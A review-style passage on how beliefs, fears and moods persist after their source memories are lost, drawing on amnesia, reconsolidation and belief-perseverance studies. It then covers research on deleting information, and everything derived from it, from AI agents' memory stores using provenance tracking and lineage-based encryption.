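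The opposite losses make this persuasive because they rule out the explanation that facts are harder to learn than reactions, so any brain damage affects facts first. The hippocampal patient alone couldn't rule that out. However, all three patients met the stimuli after their brain damage, so the hippocampal patient never formed a lasting record of them. The bitten man has remembered the bite and tensed at barks for a year, and the study can't show what would happen to his fear if someone removed that existing record.

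People with amnesia can also come to like or dislike things for reasons they can't recall. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied patients with a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients heard unfamiliar melodies and, five minutes later, chose between these and new ones. They preferred the melodies they had heard as much as the control subjects did, although they were much worse at recognising them. In a second experiment they saw photographs of two men, with invented life stories that made one a "good guy" and the other a "bad guy". About 20 days later the patients recalled almost nothing of the stories, but 78 per cent preferred the good guy.

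That is a long time for an impression to last after the reasons for it are forgotten, and such an impression is closer to a belief about someone than a flinch is. But the patients rated the two men less extremely than the control subjects did. Being able to recall the reasons for an impression may strengthen it, although the patients may have taken in less of the stories to begin with. If recall does matter, erasing the memory behind a belief could weaken the belief without removing it.

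Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, asked whether a mood can outlast the memory of its cause. They showed sad and funny film clips to five patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, the patients took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended, and five healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details. The patients rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, after the memory test and about half an hour later, and the moods the clips produced lasted through the final rating. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and then could not recall any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

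The sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein's explanation is that people who don't know why they are sad cannot deal with the feeling. Another patient said something similar, that when she felt really sad she had to find out why. If he is right, erasing a distressing memory could prolong the distress. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out to National Geographic that the researchers could have told the patients why they were sad and seen whether that helped. Moods also persist in people with Alzheimer's disease, so the basic result doesn't depend on five patients alone. But a finding about moods that last half an hour may not apply to fears that last a year.

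### Knowing one's own character without remembering one's life

People can still know their own traits after losing memories of recent events. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, tested W.J., a student with temporary amnesia after a head injury. Five days after the injury, she could recall no events from the previous six months, which included her first term at university. She rated her traits then and again three weeks later, when her memory had recovered, and the two sets of ratings agreed. Her ratings of herself at school and at university were only weakly related, so she wasn't just describing the schoolgirl she could still remember. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews her case and several later ones.

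*Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recall a single thing he had ever done or experienced after a cardiac arrest cut off oxygen to his brain. He did not know the year of his birth or the names of any childhood friends, and he said that the British had discovered America in 1812. But when he rated his own traits on two occasions, the ratings correlated at 0.69 with each other and at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him. The correlations for healthy people his age were no higher. He could no longer describe his daughter, though, and his ratings of her did not reliably match her ratings of herself.

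A motorcycle accident left K.C. unable to recall any event from his life, and it also changed his character. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as an extroverted thrill-seeker before the accident and as reserved and rather tranquil after it. Juskenaite and colleagues report that when he rated himself on a list of traits more than ten years later, his ratings matched his mother's description of him at that time but not her description of him before the accident. He had therefore learned about his new character without being able to recall any occasion on which he had shown it.

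Klein's explanation is that semantic memory contains summaries of a person's traits, which the person can consult and update without recalling any particular event. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* supports this with the case of K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer add much new information to her semantic memory. She described herself as she had been before the illness, whereas K.C., whose semantic memory was mostly sound, had kept his description of himself up to date.

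Juskenaite and colleagues think that some patients may not need a stored summary. They suggest that a person asked whether he is independent can imagine meeting a problem, notice what he feels inclined to do, and answer from that. On Klein's account, the bitten man would still have the stored fact that he is cautious after losing his record, and that fact could become out of date. On Juskenaite's account, he would imagine climbing a ladder, feel reluctant, and conclude that he is cautious. K.R. is hard to explain on Juskenaite's account because she should have noticed her new inclinations too, though her dementia may have affected her ability to imagine such situations. Juskenaite and colleagues propose testing patients soon after a personality change, before they have had time to learn about it. They knew of no study that had done so.

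In 2014 Klein wrote that he and his colleagues had yet to find a group of patients who couldn't report their own traits reliably and accurately. Some individual patients are exceptions. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, S.G. After his brain was short of oxygen, he lost memories of his past and became less certain about his own traits. Another patient, J.S., who had damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex, rated himself inaccurately and inconsistently but could still rate someone else.

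These studies mostly measure whether people know their traits, and provide less evidence about whether the traits themselves depend on remembered events. D.B. still had a character that his daughter could recognise, which would be surprising if character consisted of memories of events. But she was describing the man she lived with after his cardiac arrest, so the match between their ratings cannot show how much he had changed. K.C. had changed, but his injuries were too widespread to tell why. He lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and parts of the thalamus, and had damage to the amygdala and several other structures. Losing his memories might have made him quieter, but so might damage to regions that have little to do with memory.

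### Keeping the record and losing the fear

Propranolol is supposed to do the reverse of what amnesia does, and the experiment with rats and a lever suggested that it can. Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet reported something similar in people in 2009. They taught volunteers to fear pictures of spiders by pairing them with electric shocks, and gave some of the volunteers propranolol when they recalled the association. According to National Geographic, those volunteers still expected a shock when they saw the picture but were not afraid of it. They were rather like Bechara's amygdala patient, who knew which stimuli signalled trouble but didn't react to them.

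The researchers measured fear by how strongly people startled, since frightened people startle more. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, from the same laboratory, lists studies in which about 40 milligrams of the drug, taken shortly before or after the reminder, reduced this response without affecting declarative memory. The fear stayed low a month later, even after researchers tried to bring it back with another shock.

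The effect then became hard to reproduce, even for the people who had discovered it. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, tried the procedure again with 44 participants and did not reduce their fear. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports an experiment in which participants learned to fear two cues and were given the drug with a reminder of one. On the third day they feared both cues equally, whether the reminder had been in the original setting or a new one. The participants had learned the fear only weakly, so this experiment was not a very good test.

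*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* reports a failure to replicate that at first looked like a success. People given propranolol responded no more strongly to a feared cue they had been reminded of than to a harmless one, but they did respond more strongly to a feared cue they had not been reminded of. In that group alone, the drug seemed to have erased one fear and spared the other. However, fear of the reminded cue was no lower than in the placebo group. The two feared cues differed because fear of the cue without a reminder was unusually high.

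Kindt's group has looked for an explanation in the reminder. On the usual theory, a reminder opens a memory to change only if it surprises the person, for instance by presenting the picture without the expected shock. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) gave three groups no surprise, one surprise or several, and then gave everyone propranolol. One surprise had worked in an earlier study from the laboratory but did not work in this one, although problems with the fear learning again made the result hard to interpret.

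A memory may open to change only under narrow conditions, but researchers usually infer whether a person's memory opened from whether the drug worked. If they take every failure to mean that the memory stayed closed, they can never find evidence against the theory. To test the theory, they would need either a separate sign that a memory has opened or a reminder that works reliably in other laboratories.

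In *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) considered whether Gisquet-Verrier's explanation of amnesia in animals, a change of internal state, might also apply here. Their result was simpler, as propranolol reduced fear only temporarily.

Some results remain favourable. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports success in people when the reminder is the unpleasant stimulus itself. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, people with a fear of spiders faced a tarantula and then took propranolol or a placebo within five minutes. Some of those who took propranolol met a spider again two days later, and others only after four weeks. The lasting reduction in fear depended on the early meeting. If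 the drug had removed the fear on the first day, the timing of the next meeting shouldn't have mattered much. The participants may have needed the second meeting to learn that they could now approach a spider.

### Propranolol for post-traumatic stress

Treating PTSD is a much harder test than treating a laboratory fear of a picture, which is a day or two old and which nobody has arranged their life around. *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome* describes the usual procedure. The patient writes one or two pages about the traumatic event in the first person and the present tense, concentrating on the worst moment and describing at least five bodily sensations. Once a week for six weeks, the patient takes propranolol, waits about 75 minutes, and reads the account aloud. Patients can add details that come back to them during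 the week.

So a patient who recovers still remembers the event. If the bitten man had this treatment, he would read about the dog six times and probably remember the afternoon better afterward than before.

The most recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combined seven trials with 251 participants and found a relative risk of 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). At face value, this means that people given propranolol had about a third fewer bad outcomes than people given something else.

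That number is not enough to tell whether blunting a recalled memory works, because four of the seven trials tested whether propranolol affects the first storage of a memory. They gave the drug within hours or days of an accident or assault, in the hope of preventing PTSD. These four trials were also very small. In one of them, after a month, 1 of 10 people on propranolol and 6 of 20 on placebo had PTSD, but by three months the figures were 1 of 11 and 2 of 15. A difference that depends on so few people could easily be chance.

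The other three trials combined the drug with recall, and their results differ. Alain Brunet and colleagues randomised 61 people with long-standing PTSD in Canada. Those who took propranolol improved more than those on placebo and were still doing better six months later. Pascal Roullet and colleagues ran a similar trial in France with 66 people. Both groups improved substantially, with no significant difference between them during the six weeks. Three months afterwards, the propranolol group had continued to improve while the placebo group had got worse. The third trial, in Nepal, compared the treatment with the antidepressant paroxetine. Both groups improved, but the trial had no placebo group, so it cannot show how much either drug contributed.

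Li and colleagues point out that reading the account aloud six times is itself a form of exposure, an established treatment for PTSD. This could explain why Roullet's placebo patients did so well. It also makes any benefit of propranolol difficult to interpret. The patients took it before they began to read, so it was active while they recalled the trauma. It may have disrupted the re-storage of the fear, or it may have made the reading calmer and therefore better practice. The trials measured symptoms, which would improve in either case.

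### Keeping a belief after losing the evidence

In the amnesia studies, people forgot the reasons for an attitude. Reasons can also turn out to be false, and Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested what happens to a belief when they do. In two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and were then told they had done well or badly. The researchers had decided the scores in advance and later told many of the participants so. Those who were told understood and accepted this, but the ones who had "succeeded" still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better next time, than the ones who had "failed". Observers made the same mistake about the participants they had watched.

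People may cling to beliefs about themselves out of vanity or hurt, so Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a subject that their students had little reason to care about: whether people who take risks make good firefighters. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each had answered a questionnaire about risky choices. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he preferred caution. Later the researchers told some of the students that they had invented both cases, assigned the two versions at random, and did not know how risk-taking actually relates to success as a firefighter.

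In the second experiment, some students also wrote an explanation of the pattern before learning it was invented. All 60 students then predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer five new questions. The table shows the predicted percentage of risky answers from successful firefighters minus the percentage from unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means the students associated risk-taking with success. Each average comes from ten students.

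| What happened after reading the cases | Cases favoured risk | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After the debriefing, the gap between students who had read different cases was still 36 points. Chance alone decided which cases a student read, so the gap would have been close to zero if the debriefing had returned everyone to what they would otherwise have thought. Among students who had written an explanation, more than four-fifths of the original gap remained. Explaining the pattern made beliefs more persistent when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures, though the effect was not statistically significant on one of the measures taken alone.

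The researchers proposed that people who notice a pattern look for a cause, and that the cause then supports the belief by itself. A student might reason that a firefighter who won't take risks will stand outside while people die in the building. That reasoning uses nothing from the two case studies, so it is just as convincing after the student learns that the cases were fiction. Students who had read the opposite version could reason equally well that a reckless firefighter rushes in without weighing the danger. In the first experiment, students who wrote general explanations like these kept their beliefs more firmly than students who only restated what the two firefighters had chosen. The second experiment showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

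In interviews afterwards, the students could all describe the debriefing accurately, and none doubted it. They thought the invented cases were irrelevant because the relationship they had seen seemed to be true anyway. Some worried about the experiment because they could not imagine how the researchers would convince anyone of the opposite.

The students' persistence can be partly defended. A false example can draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of genuine evidence he had ignored, and philosophers disagree about whether people should give up a belief once they lose their original reasons for it. Anderson and colleagues accept that an individual student may have been reasonable, but they object to the overall pattern. The same student could have formed either belief, depending on which invented cases he happened to read, and the two beliefs can't both be right.

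Similarly, people go on using a false news claim in their reasoning after they have read a correction, which is known as the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard. A later report said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features such as the thick smoke. The correction worked better when it also offered another cause, such as arson, which fits the idea that people hold on to an explanation until they have a replacement. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, although the average remaining effect was small.

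None of these people had lost their memory of the evidence. The students still remembered both firefighters, which may have helped sustain their belief, so these experiments cannot show what erasing those memories would have done. Anderson and colleagues think the explanation can support the belief on its own. If so, erasing the memories would not be enough to remove the belief. The man who was bitten, for example, may have reasoned that the breed is dangerous because people once bred it for fighting. He could lose every memory of the bite and still find that argument convincing.

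He would also be harder to correct. Ross and colleagues found that debriefing generally removed students' false beliefs about themselves when it explained the perseverance effect, including how an impression can survive the loss of its evidence. A person can use that explanation only if he knows which of his impressions came from the discredited source. A student who remembers the fake score can discount what he concluded from it, but a man with no memory of the bite would have no reason to suspect that his opinion of the breed began with one dog.

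## Deleting from a memory store and everything written from it

Unlike the bitten man, an AI agent can record in its memory store where its beliefs came from. Someone who deletes an entry can then find the later entries that depended on it, but still has to decide how many of those to delete.

### Which other beliefs should go

Jon Doyle, in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), described a program that makes this decision from the reasons for each belief. Suppose the courier firm's agent has four beliefs:

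1. A dog bit a driver at 14 Mill Lane.
2. A dangerous dog lives at 14 Mill Lane.
3. Roadworks block the pavement in Mill Lane.
4. Drivers should not deliver on foot in Mill Lane.

The agent took belief 1 from the driver's report and belief 3 from a council notice. Belief 1 is its only reason for belief 2. The agent has two separate reasons for belief 4: the dog and the roadworks.

Doyle's program labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. If the driver admits that he mixed up two addresses, belief 1 goes out and so does belief 2, but belief 4 stays in because of the roadworks. Once the roadworks finish, belief 4 goes out too. The program also rejects circular support. If someone had also entered the ban on foot deliveries as a reason to think the dog dangerous, beliefs 2 and 4 would support each other, but the program would still label both "out"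 once beliefs 1 and 3 were out.

A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The agent might assume a gate is open unless someone has reported it locked, so deleting the report would add a belief. Beliefs that are out stay in the program's memory with their justifications, so that it can restore them without deriving them again. That helps if the driver was right the first time, but anyone who inspects the store can still read the withdrawn belief. Kumiho, a recent memory system for AI agents, similarly keeps every old version of a memory and uses tags to mark the active one, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

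Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) treated the problem as one of logic in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, where they called removing a belief "contraction". In their theory, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If we ignore the roadworks, the agent therefore cannot drop belief 4 and keep both belief 2 and the rule that drivers never deliver on foot near a dangerous dog. It must also drop one of those, and logic does not determine which. To decide, the agent lists every set of its beliefs that is as large as it can be without implying belief 4, chooses the best of these sets by some ranking of what matters most to keep, and keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen sets share.

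This method is designed to lose as little as possible, which suits correction better than erasure. It also does not track which beliefs support others. If the agent gives up belief 1, the theory allows it to keep belief 2, because a dangerous dog could live at number 14 without having bitten anyone.

The theory's most disputed requirement, recovery, causes a further problem for erasure. It requires that an agent that gives up a belief and later accepts it again should get back everything it lost. If *K* is the original set of beliefs, *K* ÷ *p* is what remains after giving up *p*, and Cn adds everything that follows logically, then

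*K* ⊆ Cn((*K* ÷ *p*) ∪ {*p*})

To satisfy this, the agent has to keep conditionals such as "if a dog bit a driver at 14 Mill Lane, a dangerous dog lives there". In a store of private information, such a sentence could reveal much of what the user wanted removed.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people do not keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and are right not to, because the reasons would clutter a limited memory. If people had to give up every belief whose justification they had lost, they would lose most of what they know. He proposed that people should drop a belief only when they come to think their reasons for it were bad. On his view, a student who no longer connects an opinion with a discredited case study may reasonably keep the opinion.

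Clutter is much less of a problem for a computer, which can list an entry's sources in a few numbers. But a language model that writes a summary doesn't produce a reliable list of the earlier entries it relied on. The surrounding software can only record which entries were in view when the summary was written. Keeping such a record for every entry produces a provenance graph, with arrows from each entry to the later ones written with it in view.

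### What agents keep after a deletion request

Most current agents have no complete provenance graph, a record of which memories were written from which others. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) illustrates the result with a user called Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it writes a profile of Alice from the summary. If Alice then has her message deleted, the code may remain in the summary, the note and the profile, which are derived memories, meaning the agent wrote them from earlier ones.

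In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems and a model that reads the whole conversation. They generated 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, and made a second version of each without the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can supply that fact in the second version, because otherwise a system that never stored anything would score very well.

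No system passed more than 1.5 per cent of the requests, partly because the standard is strict. A request fails if the agent gives one wrong answer about the fact, reveals the fact under any of five kinds of indirect or manipulative questioning, or forgets one of three unrelated facts from the same conversation. But even on direct questions about the forgotten facts, the best memory system was right only 40.6 per cent of the time.

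Many of the failures had simple causes. The most basic system, which stores every message and searches for relevant ones, has no way to delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as one more message. Another compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. A third, LangMem, did delete memories, but with one language model it also deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including the user's street address. The agents handled requests to replace a fact better, and with the two stronger language models they usually gave the new value. However, the old value was still in the store, and the agents often revealed it when questioned indirectly.

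*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent with a twin. The first agent received a secret and wrote a summary, and then the original message was deleted. The twin went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. This is close to a direct test of counterfactual erasure. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases, and never from the twin.

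The main experiment made recovery easy, because the "summary" was the stored messages joined word for word. In a second experiment, the researchers removed every complete copy of a three-part code but left its parts in separate entries, along with a public rule for combining them. Three language models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases. With one part missing, none of them could reconstruct it, but they often revealed the other two parts.

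An agent can also restore a secret to its own memory. In another experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the agent recovered a secret and then saved it as a new entry. One model had recovered the secret in 76 cases. In a fresh session, it could give the secret again in 64 of them without the new entry and in all 76 with it. The new entry had little consistent effect on the other two models. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that another audit of leaks from agent memories did not test whether deleted information comes back over longer use.

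These tests measure whether an agent will reveal deleted information, but that information can also affect what the agent does. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use tools and save what they learn, including summaries, earlier search results and step-by-step procedures. After someone deleted an original entry, 92.4 to 99.5 per cent of the later action records the researchers examined in six memory systems still used the deleted information. A courier agent that kept its rule about Mill Lane would also be using deleted information.

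Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, claim that a deleted record still has a subtler effect after searches stop returning it. They measured how the other search results changed in meaning after a deletion, and found a larger change than their baseline in 53 of 54 comparisons. An outsider with five queries could detect the effect with 61.1 per cent accuracy, which is too low to help an attacker much. Other records move up to fill the gap, so some change is inevitable. Showing that the deleted record still has influence therefore requires a comparison with a store that never held it, as in the twin experiments.

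### Following a message through later replies

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes a system called DeLLM that keeps a provenance graph of a conversation. Its central idea is tainting. A message taints every reply that the model wrote with that message in view, every reply written with one of those replies in view, and so on. The set to delete, Dep(*m*), consists of the message *m* and everything it taints:

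Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*) for every reply *m′* that had *m* in view

In her example, the user says "I live in Paris" in message 1 and the model acknowledges this in message 2. Messages 3 to 8 are three questions from the user, each followed by the model's answer.

| Reply | Messages in view | Tainted by message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

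Messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 therefore have to be deleted. The first two state openly where the user lives, and a reader could still infer it from messages 4 and 8 if only the first two were deleted.

Showing the model only recent messages doesn't solve the problem, because its replies can pass on information from messages that are no longer in view. In another version of the conversation, the model sees only the last five messages. When it writes message 8, it can't see message 1, but it can see message 4, which it wrote with message 1 in view.

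This definition differs from Doyle's because it serves a different purpose. In his program, a belief with two separate justifications survives the loss of one, because Doyle wanted to know whether the agent still had a good reason for the belief. In DeLLM, a reply written with two messages in view is deleted if the user deletes either. A user who wants a secret deleted needs to know whether an entry might contain it, and a second good reason for the entry doesn't rule that out.

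Many chat systems always include the previous exchange when they generate a reply. Each reply therefore depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting a message and everything written from it would mean deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by showing the model at most five stored messages, the ones most similar in meaning to the new question. This limits what a deletion removes, but the model may miss something relevant. On a set of questions about human conversations, DeLLM with gpt-4.1-nano answered 79 per cent correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the same model when it could see everything.

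Ohrimenko's main test of deletion used 100 invented people. For each person, the system received ten personal facts and a request to remove one, then answered questions about that fact and three others. An ordinary agent with memory, using gpt-4.1-nano and told to remove things on request, fell from 100 per cent to 96 per cent accuracy on the fact it was asked to remove. DeLLM fell from 100 per cent to 2.5 per cent, close to the 1 per cent the model scored by guessing with no memory. DeLLM's accuracy on the other three facts stayed at 100 per cent.

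On longer facts about fictitious authors, an ordinary agent using gpt-5-nano improved from 89 to 95 per cent after requests to delete the facts. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the requests repeated the facts closer to the later questions.

A simpler approach is to delete every message similar enough in meaning to the request. In a test with 20 of the invented people, a loose threshold reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to 9 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on the retained facts from 100 to 86 per cent. Matching DeLLM on forgetting required a threshold so loose that accuracy on the retained facts fell to 25.8 per cent. Similarity is a poor guide here because it can miss replies that depend on a message and flag others that don't.

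These requests identified the exact message to remove. A real user might ask the agent to forget "where I live", and someone would then have to work out which messages that covers. Ohrimenko suggests showing users the full list of messages before deleting them, with the reason each one is included.

### The cost of counting everything in view

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, applies the same rule to summaries, profiles and other memories that an agent writes from earlier ones. Every entry the model can see while writing counts as a parent of what it writes. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing how the model works, because a message can't influence an entry through the store if the model couldn't see the message, or anything descended from it, while writing the entry.

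The system also deals with copies that ordinary deletion leaves behind. A database often keeps the text of deleted rows until it reuses the space, and backups keep it too. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, a widely used memory system, and found that its delete operation wrote the deleted memory's text to a history file.

LinEra encrypts each entry with a key that it computes partly from the keys of the entry's parents. To forget a source, it permanently destroys its ability to compute that source's key. Nobody can then compute the descendants' keys, so every copy of the descendants becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups that nobody has located.

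The researchers tested this by hiding 71 secrets in ten long conversations and having a small language model write summaries and facts from those conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched for the secrets as an attacker would after stealing every file and all the current keys.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, fully or in part |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
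| A separate key for each entry | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar entries in view as parents | 13 of 71 |
| LinEra, counting everything in view | 0 of 71 |

If each entry is encrypted with its own key, deleting that key makes the original message unreadable. But the model had copied 60 of the secrets word for word into other entries, which had different keys and stayed readable. The third method relies on a guess about which entries influenced the model. It removes far less, but the topic of 13 secrets still leaked, such as the fact that Alice had a new door code.

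The drawback of counting everything is that the agent loses many memories that have nothing to do with the secret. Suppose users ask to forget a randomly chosen share *p* of the original messages. Each message then has a probability of 1 − *p* of remaining. A memory with *f* original messages behind it survives only if all of them remain, so its probability of surviving is about

(1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

If *p* is 1 per cent, the agent keeps 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent, of memories with 4 sources and loses about 4 per cent. With 147 sources, it keeps 0.99¹⁴⁷, or about 23 per cent, and loses about 77 per cent.

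Source counts as large as 147 are realistic. In the main experiment, the model wrote its memories after reading a whole session and the three most relevant earlier memories, which had sources of their own, so a memory had 181.5 sources on average. The formula gives a loss of 84 per cent for 181.5 sources, but some memories had far fewer and were much more likely to survive. Averaging the formula over the actual source counts gives a loss of 77.2 per cent. The researchers measured a loss of 73.0 per cent.

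They then had the model write facts from four messages at a time without reading any earlier memories. This reduced the average number of sources to 3.8 and the loss to 3.8 per cent. The agent also answered questions better, perhaps because a small model leaves out less when it has less to summarise. But it copied 68 secrets word for word instead of 60, so short extracts are a worse choice for a system that doesn't track where its memories came from.

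Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When the researchers added LinEra to Mem0 and deleted two of six messages, only 1 of the agent's 11 memories survived. A company that wanted to honour deletion requests this way would probably have to redesign how its agent writes memories.

### Writing the lost memories again

The agent can replace a lost summary by summarising the remaining original messages, if it still has them. Ameur and colleagues tested this by deleting 1 per cent of the messages and asking only questions whose evidence remained. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

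| How the agent wrote its memories | Score before forgetting | After forgetting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions and earlier memories | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four messages at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Even when deleting 10 per cent of the messages destroyed every memory written from whole sessions, rewriting the memories brought the score back to 27.3 in 27 minutes. But the method depends on keeping the original conversations, so a company that discards them to protect its users' privacy could not use it.

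The rewritten summary is also the best available approximation of what the agent would have written had it never received the message. It is only an approximation because the conversation might have gone differently without that message.

MemoRepair, a system proposed by Zhao and colleagues, extends rewriting to procedures and saved results. It first makes everything derived from the deleted entry unavailable, so that the agent can't act on it in the meantime. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and returns a rebuilt entry to use only after that entry and everything it depends on have passed a set of checks. When the researchers checked only that rebuilt entries had the right format, 88.6 per cent of the faulty ones got through.

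Rebuilding was much less successful here than with summaries. After a deletion, MemoRepair returned 22.4 per cent of the entries it classed as repairable in one collection of tasks and only 5.1 per cent in the other. Many of the entries in the second collection had needed the deleted one as a direct input, so they couldn't be computed without it, whereas a summary of forty messages can still be written from the other thirty-nine.

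MemoRepair can guarantee that no stale entry remains in use only if its provenance graph is complete, because one missing link can hide a whole chain of later entries. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the links at random, 17.7 per cent of the entries that should have been unavailable stayed in use. With 5 per cent of the links missing, 61.8 per cent did. LinEra also depends on complete links, and a tool that lets the model read memories without going through LinEra would result in missing links.

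### A store from which facts can be subtracted

All this tracing is necessary because a summary mixes its sources in a way that nobody can reverse. Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, describes a memory in which the mixture is a simple sum. The system turns each fact into a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the cue and one for the content. It combines the two into a single vector and adds this to the memory:

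*M* = (*k*₁ ⊛ *v*₁) + (*k*₂ ⊛ *v*₂) + … + (*k*ₙ ⊛ *v*ₙ)

Here *k* is the cue, *v* is the content, and ⊛ combines them in a way the system can approximately undo. Given a cue, the system retrieves something close to the matching content, with some noise from the other facts. To remove the second fact, it recomputes *k*₂ ⊛ *v*₂ from the original text and subtracts it from *M*.

The test used a very small network that had to recall five invented codes at a time from the middle of random text. Subtracting one code reduced recall of it from 82.5 per cent to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected by chance. Recall of the other four rose slightly, to 84.1 per cent, because there was less noise. Results were similar for texts four times as long as the training texts.

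This comes closer to counterfactual erasure than a text summary allows, because the remaining sum is the one the system would have had without the fact. The work is a preprint by one author, though, and the codes were unrelated to each other. If an agent read a code from such a memory and then wrote a note about it, the note would be a separate item in the sum and would remain after the original fact was subtracted. The memory also added little to a model that works with whole words. Fountzoulas suggests that exact recall helps less there because the words around a repeated word are usually different each time.

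### What no store can fix

Ameur and colleagues note that even a perfect store leaves three gaps. The first is repetition. If Alice gives her door code in two messages and has one deleted, the agent still has the code. The same problem arises when another message implies the fact. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says he lives in Paris and usually runs by the Seine. DeLLM records no link between these statements because it tracks only what was in the model's context, and the user wrote both.

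Conversation makes this worse, because users respond to what an agent tells them. An agent might recommend a run by the Seine because it knows the user lives in Paris, and the user might reply that the river was lovely. DeLLM would remove the recommendation along with "I live in Paris" but keep the user's reply. LinEra would also treat the reply as an original source with no parents. The proof behind LinEra's rule assumes that the original messages are independent, but messages in a conversation rarely are, even when they all come from one person.

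The second gap is copies outside the store. If the assistant has already emailed Alice's door code to a plumber, changing its own memory won't affect the email. Xie and colleagues add that agents that use tools can leave information in caches, logs and other companies' services.

The third is whatever the model's weights already contain. When Ohrimenko asked gpt-4.1-nano about the fictitious authors without giving it any memory, 32.5 per cent of its answers still counted as correct. Some may have been lucky guesses or marked leniently, and some may have come from training, since the questions belong to a public test set. DeLLM brought accuracy down to 27.5 per cent after deletion, and deleting from a store could not be expected to lower accuracy much below that of a model with no store.

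Removing information from the weights is a separate task with its own methods, and it doesn't make up for failing to clean the store. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports tests of models that had undergone unlearning, with and without access to a persistent memory. In the clearest case, access to the memory raised the model's score on the supposedly forgotten material from 16.8 to 30.1 per cent, although for one model the average rise was slight.

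Zhao and colleagues tested repairs on an agent that had learned a skill partly by training on material that someone later deleted. When they repaired only the weights, the agent used outdated information from the store in 83.4 per cent of its later actions. Repairing only the store reduced this to zero, but the network suppressed only 12.5 per cent of the deleted material when tested on it directly. Repairing both kept the use of outdated information at zero and raised suppression to 86.4 per cent.

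## Removing what a neural network learned from chosen data

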